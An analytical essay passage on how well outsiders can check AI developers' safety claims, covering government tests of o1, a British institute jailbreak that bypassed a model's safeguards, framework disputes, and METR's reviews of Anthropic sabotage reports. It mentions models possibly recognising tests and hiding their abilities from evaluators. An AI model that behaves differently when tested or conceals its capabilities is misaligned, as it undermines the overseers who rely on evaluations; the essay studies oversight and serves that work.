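Government testers have published few results that readers can compare directly with a developer's claims. One example is the joint tests of OpenAI's o1 model that the American and British institutes released in December 2024. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. The American institute tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges, and it solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. Someone who saw only OpenAI's rating wouldn't have known that o1 did better than those models. The two findings don't conflict, because a model can outperform other models and still fall below the level that its developer calls medium risk.

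The British institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in 2026 cast doubt on a developer's safeguards more directly. The institute couldn't confirm OpenAI's fix before release, so anyone relying on the company's announcement had to trust OpenAI about safeguards that government testers had just bypassed.

People outside government have also accused developers of breaking their own published frameworks. The complaints about xAI's coding model and Google's Deep Think mode required no private access, because each company's promise and conduct were public.

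Both disputes are mostly about what the developer's promise covered. One is about whether xAI's limit on lying applied to coding models, and the other is about whether Deep Think needed new evaluations if Google had already evaluated the model behind it. A developer could settle such questions in advance by listing the models and changes each limit applies to.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder for outsiders to check. Only someone with the company's internal data could tell that it might have crossed the threshold in July. METR's finding doesn't establish that Anthropic broke a commitment, because that also depends on whether the promised protections were in place.

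### How much the record can support

The table covers METR's main checks. The last column gives the answer for someone who had read only the developer's public disclosures or, for Sol, only the developer's benchmark scores.

| Developer's report | What METR found | Kind of fault | Would relying on it have misled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, 2025 | A wrong answer about training, corrected before publication; too much confidence in some tests | False statement, apparently honest; weak argument | Not about the level of risk |
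| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, early 2026 | "0 of 16" left out five people's first answers; the model may recognise tests | Overstatement; weak argument; missing assumption | Not about the level of risk, but about how well the evidence supported it |
| Anthropic's section on automated research, February 2026 | A missing answer counted as a no; a survey that couldn't show the risk to be very low | False statement; weak argument | The conclusion held, but METR needed outside evidence to accept it |
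| OpenAI's benchmark scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | No robust estimate of its own | None established | Unknown |
| Anthropic's section on automated research, August 2026 | The speed-up was close to the threshold and may have passed it | Omission; soon outdated | Yes, about the speed-up and the threshold |

For all four Anthropic reports in the table, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low. This is encouraging but weak evidence that such conclusions are reliable. Even if a quarter of such conclusions were wrong, four in a row would be right about 32% of the time. The four reports also overlap, since two concern the same model.

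None of these cases tested what happens when a reviewer thinks a model is too dangerous to release. METR rates an objection "critical" if it is serious enough to make METR reject the main conclusion, and it rated no objection critical in the reviews of the pilot report or of Opus 4.6. A developer would face much more pressure to withhold evidence, or to use a veto, if the reviewer were about to recommend against a launch worth billions of dollars than if the reviewer were likely to agree with the developer.

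The developers whose reports METR checked had also volunteered for review. METR lists 15 model evaluations and says 12 were partnerships with developers, all covering models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Google, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, but there is no comparable public series of checks on their reports. Developers that invite outside review probably write better reports than those that don't, so the faults METR found may be milder than those in other developers' reports.

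METR's dependence on companies' goodwill makes this worse. It takes no payment, but it needs companies to give it access, and it says the need for good working relationships affected how it designed its spring exercise. It offered participants a "silent exit option", which apparently let a company leave without public notice. This may have persuaded hesitant companies to join, but it also means the public can't treat a company's absence from the final report as bad news, because outsiders don't know whether it ever took part.

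A second reviewer might have disagreed with METR on several of these judgements, but there seldom is one. Government reviewers only partly solve this problem, because some of them work with METR, which is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. If METR overlooks a way that models hide their abilities, the official reviewers it advises may overlook it too.
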